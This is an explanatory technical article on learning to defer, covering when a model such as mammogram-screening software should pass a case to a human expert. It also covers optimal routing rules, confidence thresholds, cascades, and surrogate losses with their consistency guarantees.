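# When a deployed model should hand a decision to a human overseer

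## What it means for a model to defer

In deferral, an automated system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person, whose answer then counts as the system's answer. In the 1950s, engineers working on machines that recognise printed characters already wanted those machines to hold back doubtful readings. Software that reads medical scans or filters social media posts now uses much the same idea. Which cases the model should keep depends on how often the model errs, how often the person errs, and how many cases the person can take.

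Breast screening is one example. Screening programmes across Europe have radiologists read every mammogram twice, although Vara, a Berlin company that makes software for reading mammograms, estimates that around 97% are normal. On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a European certification for a mode in which its software reports clearly normal examinations on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reports that no radiologist reads those images and that every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist. The certificate covers organised screening only, not patients who arrive with symptoms. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*, reports that Vara has also built a system to monitor the software's accuracy in use.

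### The parts of the system

In a mammogram-screening system of this kind, the model scores how suspicious a woman's images are. The router, which determines who answers, compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the woman receives a normal result and the case closes. If it is above, a radiologist reads the images, and the radiologist's report becomes the result. The general term for the radiologist's role is "overseer", though most technical authors use "expert". *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) also uses "rejector" for the router.

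A router can be a trained function that takes in the whole case, rather than just a threshold on the model's score. This helps when the overseer's skill varies in ways that the score does not reflect. The overseer may also have information that the model lacks, such as records that privacy rules keep out of the software, and the router must also work without it.

Feedback on whether a decision was right arrives unevenly. In breast cancer screening, further tests soon show whether a woman recalled by a radiologist has cancer, but nobody checks a woman the software clears, so an error is discovered only if a tumour is found later. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed 115,973 British women for 39 months after a screen to count cancers found later. Of the 2,001 cancers in their data, 876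 were found in the original screening round, 336 before the next appointment and 789 at that appointment. Human readers had screened all these women, and some of the later tumours were probably not visible on the first images, but the delay would be the same for software. Researchers use the term selective feedback when a system learns the right answer only for the cases it hands over. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest a partial remedy for chest X-rays, in which radiologists would report a random selection of the films that the AI has cleared.

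Vara's router is one-sided because the software can close a case as "normal" but never as "cancer". Online platforms have used the reverse design. In Mozannar and Sontag's example of Facebook, an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest. A more general design has two thresholds. The model answers no at low scores and yes at high scores, and passes everything in between to a human.

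The share of cases that the model keeps is its coverage, and the remainder is the deferral rate. Coverage varies widely even among systems with the same job. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that clears normal chest X-rays and found coverage between 15.0% and 99.8%, with a mean of 42.3%. Coverage alone doesn't show whether a system is good or bad. In the study with the lowest coverage, from British hospitals, the software cleared 583 of 3,887 films and was wrong on 13, or 2.2% of those it cleared. In the study with the highest, from India, it cleared about 1.01 million films and was wrong on 1,011, or 0.1%. But the Indian software missed a third of all the abnormal films in its data, while the British software missed only 0.4%. Nearly everyone in the Indian sample was healthy, unlike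 most of the British patients. Where illness is rare, a model can miss a large share of the sick patients even when its error rate on the cases it keeps is tiny, so a designer has to specify which of these two rates the router should limit.

A router that acts on a confidence score also needs that score to be calibrated, meaning that the model should be right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% confidence. If the model is right only 95% of the time when it assigns 99% confidence, the cases it keeps at that level contain five times as many errors as the score implies.

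### Deferral, abstention, advice and approval

Several neighbouring arrangements resemble deferral from the outside, and a result about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

A model that abstains declines to answer and incurs a fixed penalty, regardless of who or what decides next. The penalty stands in for everything that happens afterward. Abstention differs from deferral in its fallback, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a paper on ranking and recommendation systems, explains. In those systems, abstaining often means reverting to a default ranking. In learning to defer, the fallback is usually a human expert, and the designer has to model how well that expert performs.

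A model that only gives advice leaves every decision to a person. Computer-aided detection, on sale since the early 2000s, marks a region of a scan for a doctor to inspect. Later products also rate how suspicious the finding is, but a doctor still reads every image. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) concerns a more selective form of advice, in which a trained policy chooses what information the person sees but the person still decides. Bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas a model that chooses which cases to hand to a person can put a wrong answer into effect without anyone checking it.

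This difference can decide whether a use is legal. Nash and colleagues explain that British regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to be the final signatory of a report, so software there may advise a radiologist but may not clear a film alone. Kelly and colleagues list three intermediate ways to fit AI into a programme of double reading: it can assist the readers, replace one of them, or sort cases into those that need one reader and those that need two. In all three, at least one person reads every image, a step that Vara's new mode drops.

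In an approval request, the system proposes one answer and the person can only accept or refuse it. Mozannar and Sontag describe such a setting as the reverse of their own, because the person does the rejecting and there is no learned router. When only two answers are possible, refusing one amounts to choosing the other, so approval is close to deferral, except that the person has already seen the model's answer and may lean towards it. When there are many possible answers, as when software proposes an edit to a program, refusing a bad answer doesn't supply a good one.

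### Labels, actions and ratings

A model that reads mammograms labels each one as cancer or not cancer. Whether the woman has cancer doesn't depend on what anyone decides, so the label is either right or wrong. Most of the theory of deferral concerns decisions like this, because it is easy to score the model and the overseer against the same correct answer.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of steps, such as running commands or sending messages. At each step, it must decide whether to take the next action or stop and ask a human. Each action changes the situation for later steps, and some actions cannot be undone. Several actions may be acceptable at a given step, so there is often no single correct answer against which to count errors. Asking delays the task, because work stops until someone replies.

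When a model rates another AI's output, it grades an answer, a proof or a log of that system's behaviour and passes the doubtful items to a person. Developers may use these ratings to train or restrict the system under review, so a wrong rating can affect much more than the item that received it. The overseer may also find the item as hard to judge as the grading model did, whereas with mammograms the theory can at least assume that a specialist is good at the task.

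### From rejecting hard cases to learning to defer

The theory began with abstention. In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out how a recognition machine should trade errors against rejections. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a constant c for a rejection, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, for example, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) traces a later approach, selective prediction, to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Selective prediction replaces the rejection penalty with a limit on how often the model may reject.

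*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two grounds for rejection, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous case lies between categories in the model's training data, while a novel case resembles nothing in that data. A model may be confidently wrong about a novel case, so a confidence threshold can catch ambiguous cases but miss novel ones.

None of this early theory had anything in it about who answers the rejected cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, put that person into the problem and gave it the name "learning to defer". Their model either predicts or outputs PASS, and after a PASS an outside decision-maker decides, possibly with extra information. Training aims at the accuracy of the pair. For each case i, let s be 0 if the model keeps it and 1 if it passes it on. The quantity to minimise is then the sum over all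 cases of

(1 − s) × (the model's loss on case i) + s × (the person's loss on case i).

Chow's objective for abstention has the same form, but with a constant in place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that if the person's loss is the same on every case, a suitable penalty for abstaining makes the two objectives identical. Abstention is therefore the special case of deferral in which the overseer performs equally well on every case.

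Whether a model should defer depends on the overseer's accuracy as well as its own. Suppose a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma but can recognise when a lesion might be of that type. A system built only to abstain when uncertain would pass all such lesions to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, patients do better with the model. Where the doctor is strong, the model should hand over cases more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. The same reasoning applies to fairness. If the doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases. A short formula gives the exact way to weigh the model's chance of error against the doctor's, but training a model to follow it is harder because the number of errors is difficult to minimise directly.

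Real records of human decisions were hard to obtain, so Madras and colleagues tested their method on simulated decision-makers: one accurate, one strongly biased, and one whose accuracy varied between groups. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) later introduced CoDoC, a system that learns to choose between an AI's reading and the ordinary clinical workflow. Compared with double reading in a British breast-screening programme, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without changing the rate of missed cancers.

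### Four simplifying assumptions

The simplest theory of deferral assumes known error rates, a fixed expert, unlimited expert time and unchanging conditions. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, but radiology alone gives reason to doubt each of them.

Knowing the error rates means knowing, for every kind of case, how likely the model and the overseer each are to be right. In practice somebody has to estimate both from data, and the data may come from a different arrangement from the one in use. Constantin points out that Vara's headline study tested a different mode from the one now certified, so its results do not directly give an error rate for examinations that no radiologist reads.

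Madras and colleagues explicitly assume a fixed expert, treating the decision-maker as an unknown function that stays the same whatever the model does. Nash and colleagues give a reason to expect otherwise. Regular exposure to normal films helps radiologists stay confident in calling a film normal, so if software removes those films, the radiologists' thresholds may shift. The router would then have changed the human error rate it relies on.

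If expert time is unlimited, the router can hand over a case whenever the overseer is more likely to be right, no matter how many cases are already waiting. But Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to a figure cited by Nash and colleagues. They also report that thresholds strict enough to catch over 99% of abnormal chest films have let software clear only 28% to 67% of the normal ones, leaving the rest for radiologists. The classical formulations assume an unchanging set of experts, but doctors may be available only at certain times, as Montreuil (2026) notes in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*.

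Conditions can also change through distribution shift, when the cases or people a system handles in use differ from those in its training data. Kelly and colleagues set their software's threshold on data from 2016 and ran it in 2023 at two London screening services, without letting it affect anyone's care. It marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The software separated cancers from normal images as well as before, but the old threshold did not suit the new population. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services.

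## The best rule when error rates are known

If the designer knows how often the model and the overseer are each right on every kind of case, a short calculation gives the best rule for deferring.

### Deriving the rule

Let x be all the information the router has about a case. Let m(x) be the chance that the model is right on such a case, and h(x) the chance that the overseer is right. Let c be the loss from asking the overseer, on a scale where a wrong answer is a loss of 1. If c = 0.05, twenty requests add up to the same loss as one error.

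If the model keeps the case, the expected loss is 1 − m(x). If the router passes it on, the expected loss is 1 − h(x) + c. The system's total loss is the sum over all cases, and the choice made on one case does not change the loss on any other. The router therefore minimises the total by taking the smaller loss each time, which means deferring when

h(x) − c > m(x).

Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule for the case where there is no penalty for asking the overseer. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues added a penalty. If the overseer has information that the router lacks, h(x) averages over it, so the router only needs an estimate of how often the overseer is right on cases that look like this one.

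Take three cases, with an asking cost of 0.05:

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Overseer's chance | Overseer's chance minus cost | Best rule | Confidence threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | keep | keep |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | keep | defer |
| C | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | defer | keep |

The best rule defers only C and scores 0.95 + 0.55 + 0.90 = 2.40 expected right answers, after subtracting a penalty for asking. The threshold uses only the model's own confidence, so it defers only B, the hardest of the three for the model. B is even harder for the overseer, so the threshold scores 0.95 + 0.45 + 0.80 = 2.20, which is worse than the 2.30 from never asking. Raising the threshold enough to defer C would still defer B, which only brings the score back to 2.30.

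Each wrong routing decision raises the expected loss by the difference between the two sides of the inequality. Here the threshold adds 0.10 by deferring B and another 0.10 by keeping C. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved this in general, and it limits the harm from errors in estimating the two chances. If the estimated difference is off by 0.02, the router adds at most 0.02 to the expected loss on that case.

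The cost c can also represent a limit on the number of referrals. If overseers can take 10% of cases, the router ranks cases by h(x) − m(x) and defers from the top until it reaches 10%. A cost that rises with the backlog is a harder problem. When cases come in a finite number of types, some common and some rare, filling the allowance exactly is like packing a suitcase with items of fixed size. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) proved in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. The difficulty goes away if the router may randomise, for example by deferring half of the cases of one borderline type.

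### When a confidence threshold is enough

Suppose the overseer has a 95% chance of being right on every case. Then h(x) is the constant 0.95, and with an asking cost of 0.05 the rule becomes "defer when m(x) is below 0.90". This is Chow's fixed threshold with a rejection penalty of 0.10, the sum of the overseer's error rate and the asking cost.

A threshold works if the overseer is equally accurate on every case, but this isn't necessary. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that a threshold on the model's true chance of being right, m(x), does as well as the best rule at every deferral rate if ranking cases by m(x) gives the same order as ranking them by m(x) − h(x). Case B doesn't meet this condition. The overseer can also be less accurate on the cases the model finds hard, as long as the overseer's accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. If the model drops from 0.95 on easy cases to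 0.55 on hard ones while the overseer drops from 0.97 to 0.80, the overseer's advantage grows from 0.02 to 0.25, so low confidence identifies the cases where deferring helps most.

Much of the evidence on thresholds comes from cascades, in which a model that uses little compute answers first and passes some inputs to one that uses more. The mathematics is the same, with the second model in the overseer's place. In 2023, Jitkrittum and colleagues built a cascade whose first model classified photographs of all kinds and whose second was a dog specialist, trained on all the dog pictures but only a few percent of the others. A confidence threshold passed on any picture where the first model had low confidence, including non-dogs that the specialist classified less accurately. A small network trained to predict when the second model would be right and the first wrong learned to pass on only the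 dogs. When the second model had trained on all the pictures, the threshold did about as well as the trained rules.

The same team found a second failure with noisy labels. They assigned random labels to the training images in some categories, so that neither model could do much better than guess there. The first model had low confidence on those images, so the threshold used its referrals on them without benefit. The human equivalent would be referring a case so ambiguous that a specialist would also have to guess. The team showed that a shift in the data between training and use could also make the threshold fail.

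Those experiments are old and used small image classifiers. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) reran a similar set-up with medical images added. The methods performed similarly on clean data, but when the second model was a specialist, the confidence threshold did extremely badly on pictures of skin lesions. A rule trained to predict the difference in correctness between the two models did well there, but failed on images of tissue in the same specialist setting. Jitkrittum and colleagues had already found that this kind of rule could fit its training data and then do poorly on new images, so replacing a threshold with a trained comparison does not guarantee improvement.

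Thresholds have done better with language models. In *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), Bouchard tested cascades drawn from eight language models on five benchmarks, using nine scores to decide when to pass a question on. Five were plain measures of confidence, based on the probabilities a model gives to its own words. Two others were trained on the actual benefit of passing a question on. The better of these two beat the best plain measure by at most 0.7 percentage points on any benchmark, and trailed it on two. However, all eight models were generalists, for which thresholds should work well in theory.

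Bouchard also showed why a score that detects the model's errors may still choose the wrong cases. The advantage of deferring by score over deferring at random grows with how well the score separates the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, but shrinks with how well it does the same for whoever answers next. Bouchard simulated scores that all detected the first model's errors equally well. When a score reflected only that model's own correctness, deferring by score beat random deferral by 3.2 to 5.7 points, depending on the benchmark. When it mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the advantage fell to between −1.8 and 2.0 points, and was negative on three of the five benchmarks.

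The hardest cases may therefore be poor candidates for deferral. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, argue that passing a question to a larger model helps mainly in the middle of the difficulty range, because both models succeed on easy questions and both fail on the hardest. On a set of school mathematics problems, ranking questions by difficulty predicted the benefit no better than chance. This result is weaker support than it looks, because they measured difficulty by the number of steps in the reference solution. That measure may have been poor, since a second score, designed to allow for a peak in the middle, also did no better than chance. Their argument doesn't depend on this result, and on questions about obscure facts they dropped the routing test because neither model knew enough for a referral to help.

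The best deferral rate can also differ between kinds of case within one task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes chains of models that look for false or unsupported statements in AI-written text. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the first model passed 20% to 30% of items to the next. For another type, every deferral rate tested reduced accuracy. The peak accuracies are probably slightly too high, because the same items were used to choose the rates and measure the results.

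All of this assumes that the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) gives an example from marking student work. With Gemini models, the small model's stated confidence did little to predict its errors, and the cascade remained measurably less accurate than the large model alone.

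### Unequal errors and several overseers

So far we have treated all errors as equally serious. In screening for disease or fraud, however, missing a danger usually does much more harm than a false alarm. The derivation still works if we compare expected losses instead of chances of being right. In the general form stated by Soen and colleagues, the model defers when its expected loss exceeds the overseer's by at least the added loss from asking.

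Weighting errors by the loss they cause can reverse the decision about whether to defer. Suppose a missed danger has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a case has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The model's better answer is "safe", which is right 95% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.50. An overseer who misses 10% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe cases is right only 90% of the time, but has an expected loss of 0.05 from missed dangers plus 0.095 from false alarms. If asking the overseer adds a loss of 0.05, the total is 0.195, which is still below 0.50. The router should therefore defer to the overseer, who is right less often than the model but misses fewer dangers.

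Real cost ratios can be larger than this. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, used synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. They derived their main cost ratio from a target of wrongly rejecting at most 5% of honest applicants. Under that ratio, a missed fraud costs about 17 times as much as a false alarm.

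A planner might also want to count a machine's error as worse than a person's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) put such a weight into its formula and tested it on photographs of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy. Some automation still made sense however large the weight, because the weight applies only to errors and the algorithm made none on roughly 40% of the images.

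With several overseers, the router computes each one's chance of being right minus the cost of asking that person, and sends the case to the person with the highest result. If the model's own chance of being right is higher than that result, the model keeps the case. The router therefore ranks a generalist who is right 92% of the time and costs 0.02 above a specialist who is right 97% of the time and costs 0.10. This rule could send every case to one outstanding person, so Alves and colleagues add a limit on each person's workload.

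*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) summarizes the rule as following whoever has the highest confidence, when all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking. That is correct only if "confidence" means the chance of being right given everything the router knows. Comparing the confidence that each party reports separately can lead to much worse decisions, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model always reports 75% confidence and is right on 75% of cases. A person reports 80% on half of the cases and 70% on the other half, and is right at those rates. Following the more confident party means using the person on the first half and the model on the second. But the model could be right on 100% of the first half and 50% of the second. The combination would then be right on only 65% of cases, compared with 75% for either party alone and 85% for the opposite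 assignment.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this danger is general for yes-or-no decisions. Any fixed rule for turning separately calibrated probabilities into a decision does worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it nearly always follows the same party. To avoid this, the router needs data on how the parties perform on the same cases, for example to determine how much weight to give the model's 75% when the person reports 80%.

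### How much deferral can gain

Compared with letting the model decide everything, deferral changes the outcome only on the cases that the router passes on. The gain in accuracy is therefore

(share of cases routed) × (overseer's accuracy on those cases − model's accuracy on those cases).

If a router sends 20% of cases to the overseer, and on those the overseer is right 85% of the time and the model 70%, overall accuracy rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. The net benefit is this gain minus any penalty for consulting the overseer. The overseer's accuracy on the other 80% of cases doesn't affect the result, so we can't tell from the overseer's overall accuracy whether deferral will help.

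Complementarity is a stricter standard because the pair has to beat both the model alone and the overseer alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the term "opportunity" for the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the human is right. This is the most that any router could add to the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of cases and the human on 80%. If their errors are independent, the opportunity is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8% of cases. If the human is also wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, the opportunity is zero. A real router will capture only part of the opportunity, since it has to choose before anyone knows who was right.

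When a model and an overseer tend to err on the same cases, they have less to gain from sharing the work, but they can still gain. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that combining an algorithm's advice with a person's own judgment can give better results than the person or the algorithm alone, even when both do worse on the same kind of case. Routing each case to either the model or the overseer can also produce a gain. Suppose half the cases are easy, and the model gets 98% of them right and the overseer 95%. On the hard half, the model gets 70% right and the overseer 80%. The model alone averages 84% and the overseer 87.5%, but sending only the hard cases to the overseer raises accuracy to 89%. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally meet its conditions for a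 joint gain on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting them to make different errors from people did little to help.

Raghu and colleagues did find a gain in their retinopathy study, where dividing the images between doctors and an algorithm lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone 4%. The team ranked images by the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's, which is another form of the best rule. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but by less. Part of the improvement to 3.5% came from extra opinions, because the calculation reassigned the time doctors saved on the algorithm's images to further review of the remaining ones.

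If the human is worse than the model on every kind of case, every referral lowers expected accuracy, even if asking the human takes no time or money. The best deferral rate is then zero, and choosing cases carefully only limits the loss of accuracy. *System Switch* (2026) describes a similar result with a model in the human's place. A fast model trained to choose actions in a game passed its least confident decisions to a slower, less accurate reasoning model. This worked better than passing on decisions at random, but it didn't beat the fast model alone at any deferral rate. Comparing the router only with random deferral would have made it look successful.

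An overseer who is less accurate than the model on average may still be more accurate on some cases, and whether a designer sees this can depend on how finely the router sorts the cases. Suppose the model is right on 90% of a group of cases and the overseer on 85%. A router that cannot distinguish between these cases should leave them all to the model. But if the model is right only 70% of the time on one fifth of them, and the overseer 95%, a router that can identify that fifth should pass it to the overseer, which raises accuracy in the group from 90% to 95%. To find out whether such a subset exists, the designer needs records of how the model and the overseer each answered the same cases.

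## Training a model to defer: surrogate losses and their guarantees

The best rule compares two chances that nobody knows in advance. A designer usually has records of past cases, each containing the information x about the case, the correct answer, and the overseer's answer. The designer has to use those records to train a model and a router that together rarely err.

### Why training cannot count errors directly

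The quantity to minimise is the system loss. On a single case it is

(model wrong) × (case kept) + (overseer wrong) × (case deferred),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This is Madras and colleagues' objective with every error counted as 1, and its average over all cases is the system's error rate.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's weights would change the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. An error count gives no such direction, because its slope is zero almost everywhere and it jumps where an answer flips. If a network scores "cancer" at 0.48 and "normal" at 0.52, a tiny change might move the scores to 0.481 and 0.519, but the answer stays "normal" and the count stays the same. Deferral adds a second difficulty because the model and the router have to fit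 each other. The model's error on a case matters only if the router leaves that case to the model, and the best router depends on where the model errs.

Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. For ordinary classification they usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

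### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag extended cross-entropy by treating "defer" as one more class. With K labels, the network produces K + 1 scores, and a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers p that add up to 1. The system takes whichever option has the largest p. The loss on one case is

−log p(correct label) − (overseer right) × log p(defer).

If the overseer was wrong on the case, only the first term remains, which is ordinary cross-entropy. If the overseer was right, a higher p for either the correct label or deferral lowers the loss, but the p's have a fixed total, so raising one leaves less for the other.

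To find the minimum, take all cases that share the same x. Let η₁, …, η_K be the chances that each label is correct, and let q be the chance that the overseer is right. The average loss on these cases is

−η₁ log p₁ − … − η_K log p_K − q log p(defer).

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + q. The sum is lowest when each p is proportional to its weight, so each label gets η/(1 + q) and deferral gets q/(1 + q). These values share a denominator, so deferral has the largest value exactly when q exceeds the largest η. The largest η is also the probability that a model is right if it always picks the most likely label, so this matches the best rule when deferring carries no penalty.

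Suppose three labels have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the overseer is right 80% of the time. Dividing these four probabilities by their sum, 1.8, gives 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 for the labels and 0.44 for deferral. The model defers, which is correct because 0.8 is more than 0.6. If the overseer were right only half the time, the sum would be 1.5, the most likely label would get 0.40 and deferral 0.33, and the model would decide the case itself. The deferral output has to be converted back to get the overseer's chance of being right, and the conversion can give impossible values above 1.

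The method needs one extra output unit and a new loss function. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with simulated overseers who were perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. It beat separately trained confidence estimates by about 1 percentage point on average. The gap was larger with only 2,000 training images, 70.1% against 62.3%, partly because the separate estimates needed two networks. The earlier loss of Madras and colleagues, adapted to ten categories, never learned to defer. The model's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the overseer's stayed constant, so training favoured keeping every case.

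### Three kinds of guarantee

The derivation above assumes that the network can produce the best p's for every x independently. Under that assumption, the surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent, which means that if a sequence of models brings it towards the lowest value any function could reach, the system loss also approaches its lowest possible value.

Real networks can't represent every function, and then this guarantee may be worth nothing. Suppose the system sees a single number x, and each score has to be a straight line in x. There are three kinds of case:

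| x | Correct label | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A or B, equally often | always right |
| 0 | always A | always wrong |
| 1 | always B | always wrong |

One perfect system scores A at 0, B at 2x − 1 and deferral at −2x − 1, which ranks deferral highest at x = −1, A highest at x = 0 and B highest at x = 1. But minimizing the extra-class loss produces a different system if most cases have x = −1. The formula gives 0.25 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.50 to deferral there, so A and B must have equal scores at that point. Because both scores are linear in x, they cannot cross again, so whichever label is ahead at 0 is also ahead at 1, and the system gets one of those cases wrong. Training has used the network's limited flexibility to match the odds of A and B on cases that it defers anyway.

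Realizable consistency rules out this failure. A loss has this property if, whenever the chosen class of models contains a model and router that make no errors, minimising the loss within that class finds such a pair. The property does not guarantee anything when no such pair exists, which is usually the case.

An H-consistency bound, where H stands for the class of models, applies to any data and at every stage of training. It has the form

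(system loss − best in class) ≤ Γ(surrogate loss − best in class),

with a correction term added on each side. Γ is a function that shrinks to zero as its input does. The correction is the difference between the lowest average loss that any single member of the class can reach and the average of the lowest losses reachable at each x separately. In the example it is positive for the extra-class loss, because no set of straight lines reaches the minimum at all three points. A loss can therefore satisfy an H-consistency bound and still miss a perfect system. With unrestricted models the corrections disappear, and the bound implies Bayes consistency.

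### A perfect pair can be hard to find

Linear models matter in practice because developers often keep a large pretrained network fixed and train only a final linear layer on top of it. Without deferral, if a perfect linear classifier exists, linear programming finds it quickly. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that there is no such guarantee with deferral. Even if a linear model and a linear router exist that together make no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless two classes of computational problem, NP and RP, are equal, which few theorists expect.

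The proof uses an overseer who always answers "no". Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only for cases on the right side of two flat boundaries. A perfect system defers every case on the wrong side of one boundary, where "no" is correct, and has the model apply the other boundary to the rest. Anyone who could find that system quickly could also find the two boundaries quickly, and earlier work had shown that finding them is hard.

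The team then offered two methods. One is exact and rewrites the system loss as a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables that commercial software can solve. The product (model wrong) × (case kept) isn't linear, but because both factors are 0 or 1, it equals the larger of 0 and (model wrong) − (case deferred), which a linear program can handle. This method works only for moderately sized data sets, but it can cap the deferral rate or require equal error rates across groups. The second constraint is useful because the combined system can be less fair than either the model or the overseer alone. In Mozannar and Sontag's earlier test on tweets, the classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 23 percentage points. The simulated overseer's gap was 3 points, but a router that compared their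 confidence produced a combined gap of 45.

The other way forward is a new surrogate, which they named RealizableSurrogate:

−2 log[p(correct label) + (overseer right) × p(defer)].

When the overseer is right, the loss depends only on the combined probability of the correct label and deferral, so the network doesn't have to fit the label on a case it defers. In the straight-line example, multiplying the perfect scores by an ever larger factor brings this loss toward zero for all three kinds of case. Under the extra-class loss, the same scaling makes the term for the correct label at x = −1 grow without limit.

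On synthetic data with a perfect linear pair, the exact method and RealizableSurrogate both came close to zero error, and the other methods tested did not. With some noise added and 1,000 training cases, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, RealizableSurrogate 17.8% and the extra-class loss 21.4%, so limited data left even the exact method 3.7 points above the best possible rate. RealizableSurrogate isn't convex, so gradient descent may stop at a point that isn't the minimum. The hardness theorem makes some drawback like this unavoidable, because a convex loss with the same guarantee would give a fast algorithm, which the theorem rules out.

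A model trained this way may be very bad at the cases it defers. This does no harm while someone is there to decide them, but the model is a poor fallback when nobody is. Mozannar and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss that trains the model on every case, though the guarantee then no longer holds.

### Securing both kinds of consistency

Mozannar and colleagues could not tell whether RealizableSurrogate was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. They started by rewriting the system loss. If c is the loss from deferring on a given case, the system loss equals

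c × (output is not the correct label) + (1 − c) × (output is neither the correct label nor deferral).

If the model predicts the correct label, both brackets are 0 and the loss is 0. If it predicts a wrong label, both are 1 and the loss is 1. If it defers, only the first is 1 and the loss is c. Replacing the first bracket with a smooth function of p(correct label), and the second with a smooth function of p(correct label) + p(defer), gives a family of losses. When the smooth function is the logarithm and c is the overseer's error, the result is RealizableSurrogate up to a constant factor. This version has a proven H-consistency bound with Γ(t) = √(2t).

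The bound is loose at realistic values. If training brings the surrogate loss within 0.02 of its minimum and the corrections are zero, the bound guarantees only that the error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best. To guarantee an error rate within 2 points of the best, the surrogate loss has to be within 0.0002 of its minimum.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong also compared the losses on three data sets with human answers: tweets that might be offensive, predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers. The "smooth" and "linear" variants below are two other members of their family of losses.

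| Loss | Accuracy, tweets | Accuracy, reoffending | Accuracy, photographs | Coverage, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 91.6% | 66.3% | 96.3% | 64% |
| RealizableSurrogate | 91.8% | 66.0% | 96.6% | 67% |
| Smooth variant | 92.2% | 66.2% | 96.8% | 77% |
| Linear variant | 92.0% | 66.8% | 96.6% | 77% |

A stronger theorem made little difference to accuracy here. The accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, about as much as repeated runs vary. The deferral rate on the photographs changed much more, from 36% to 23%.

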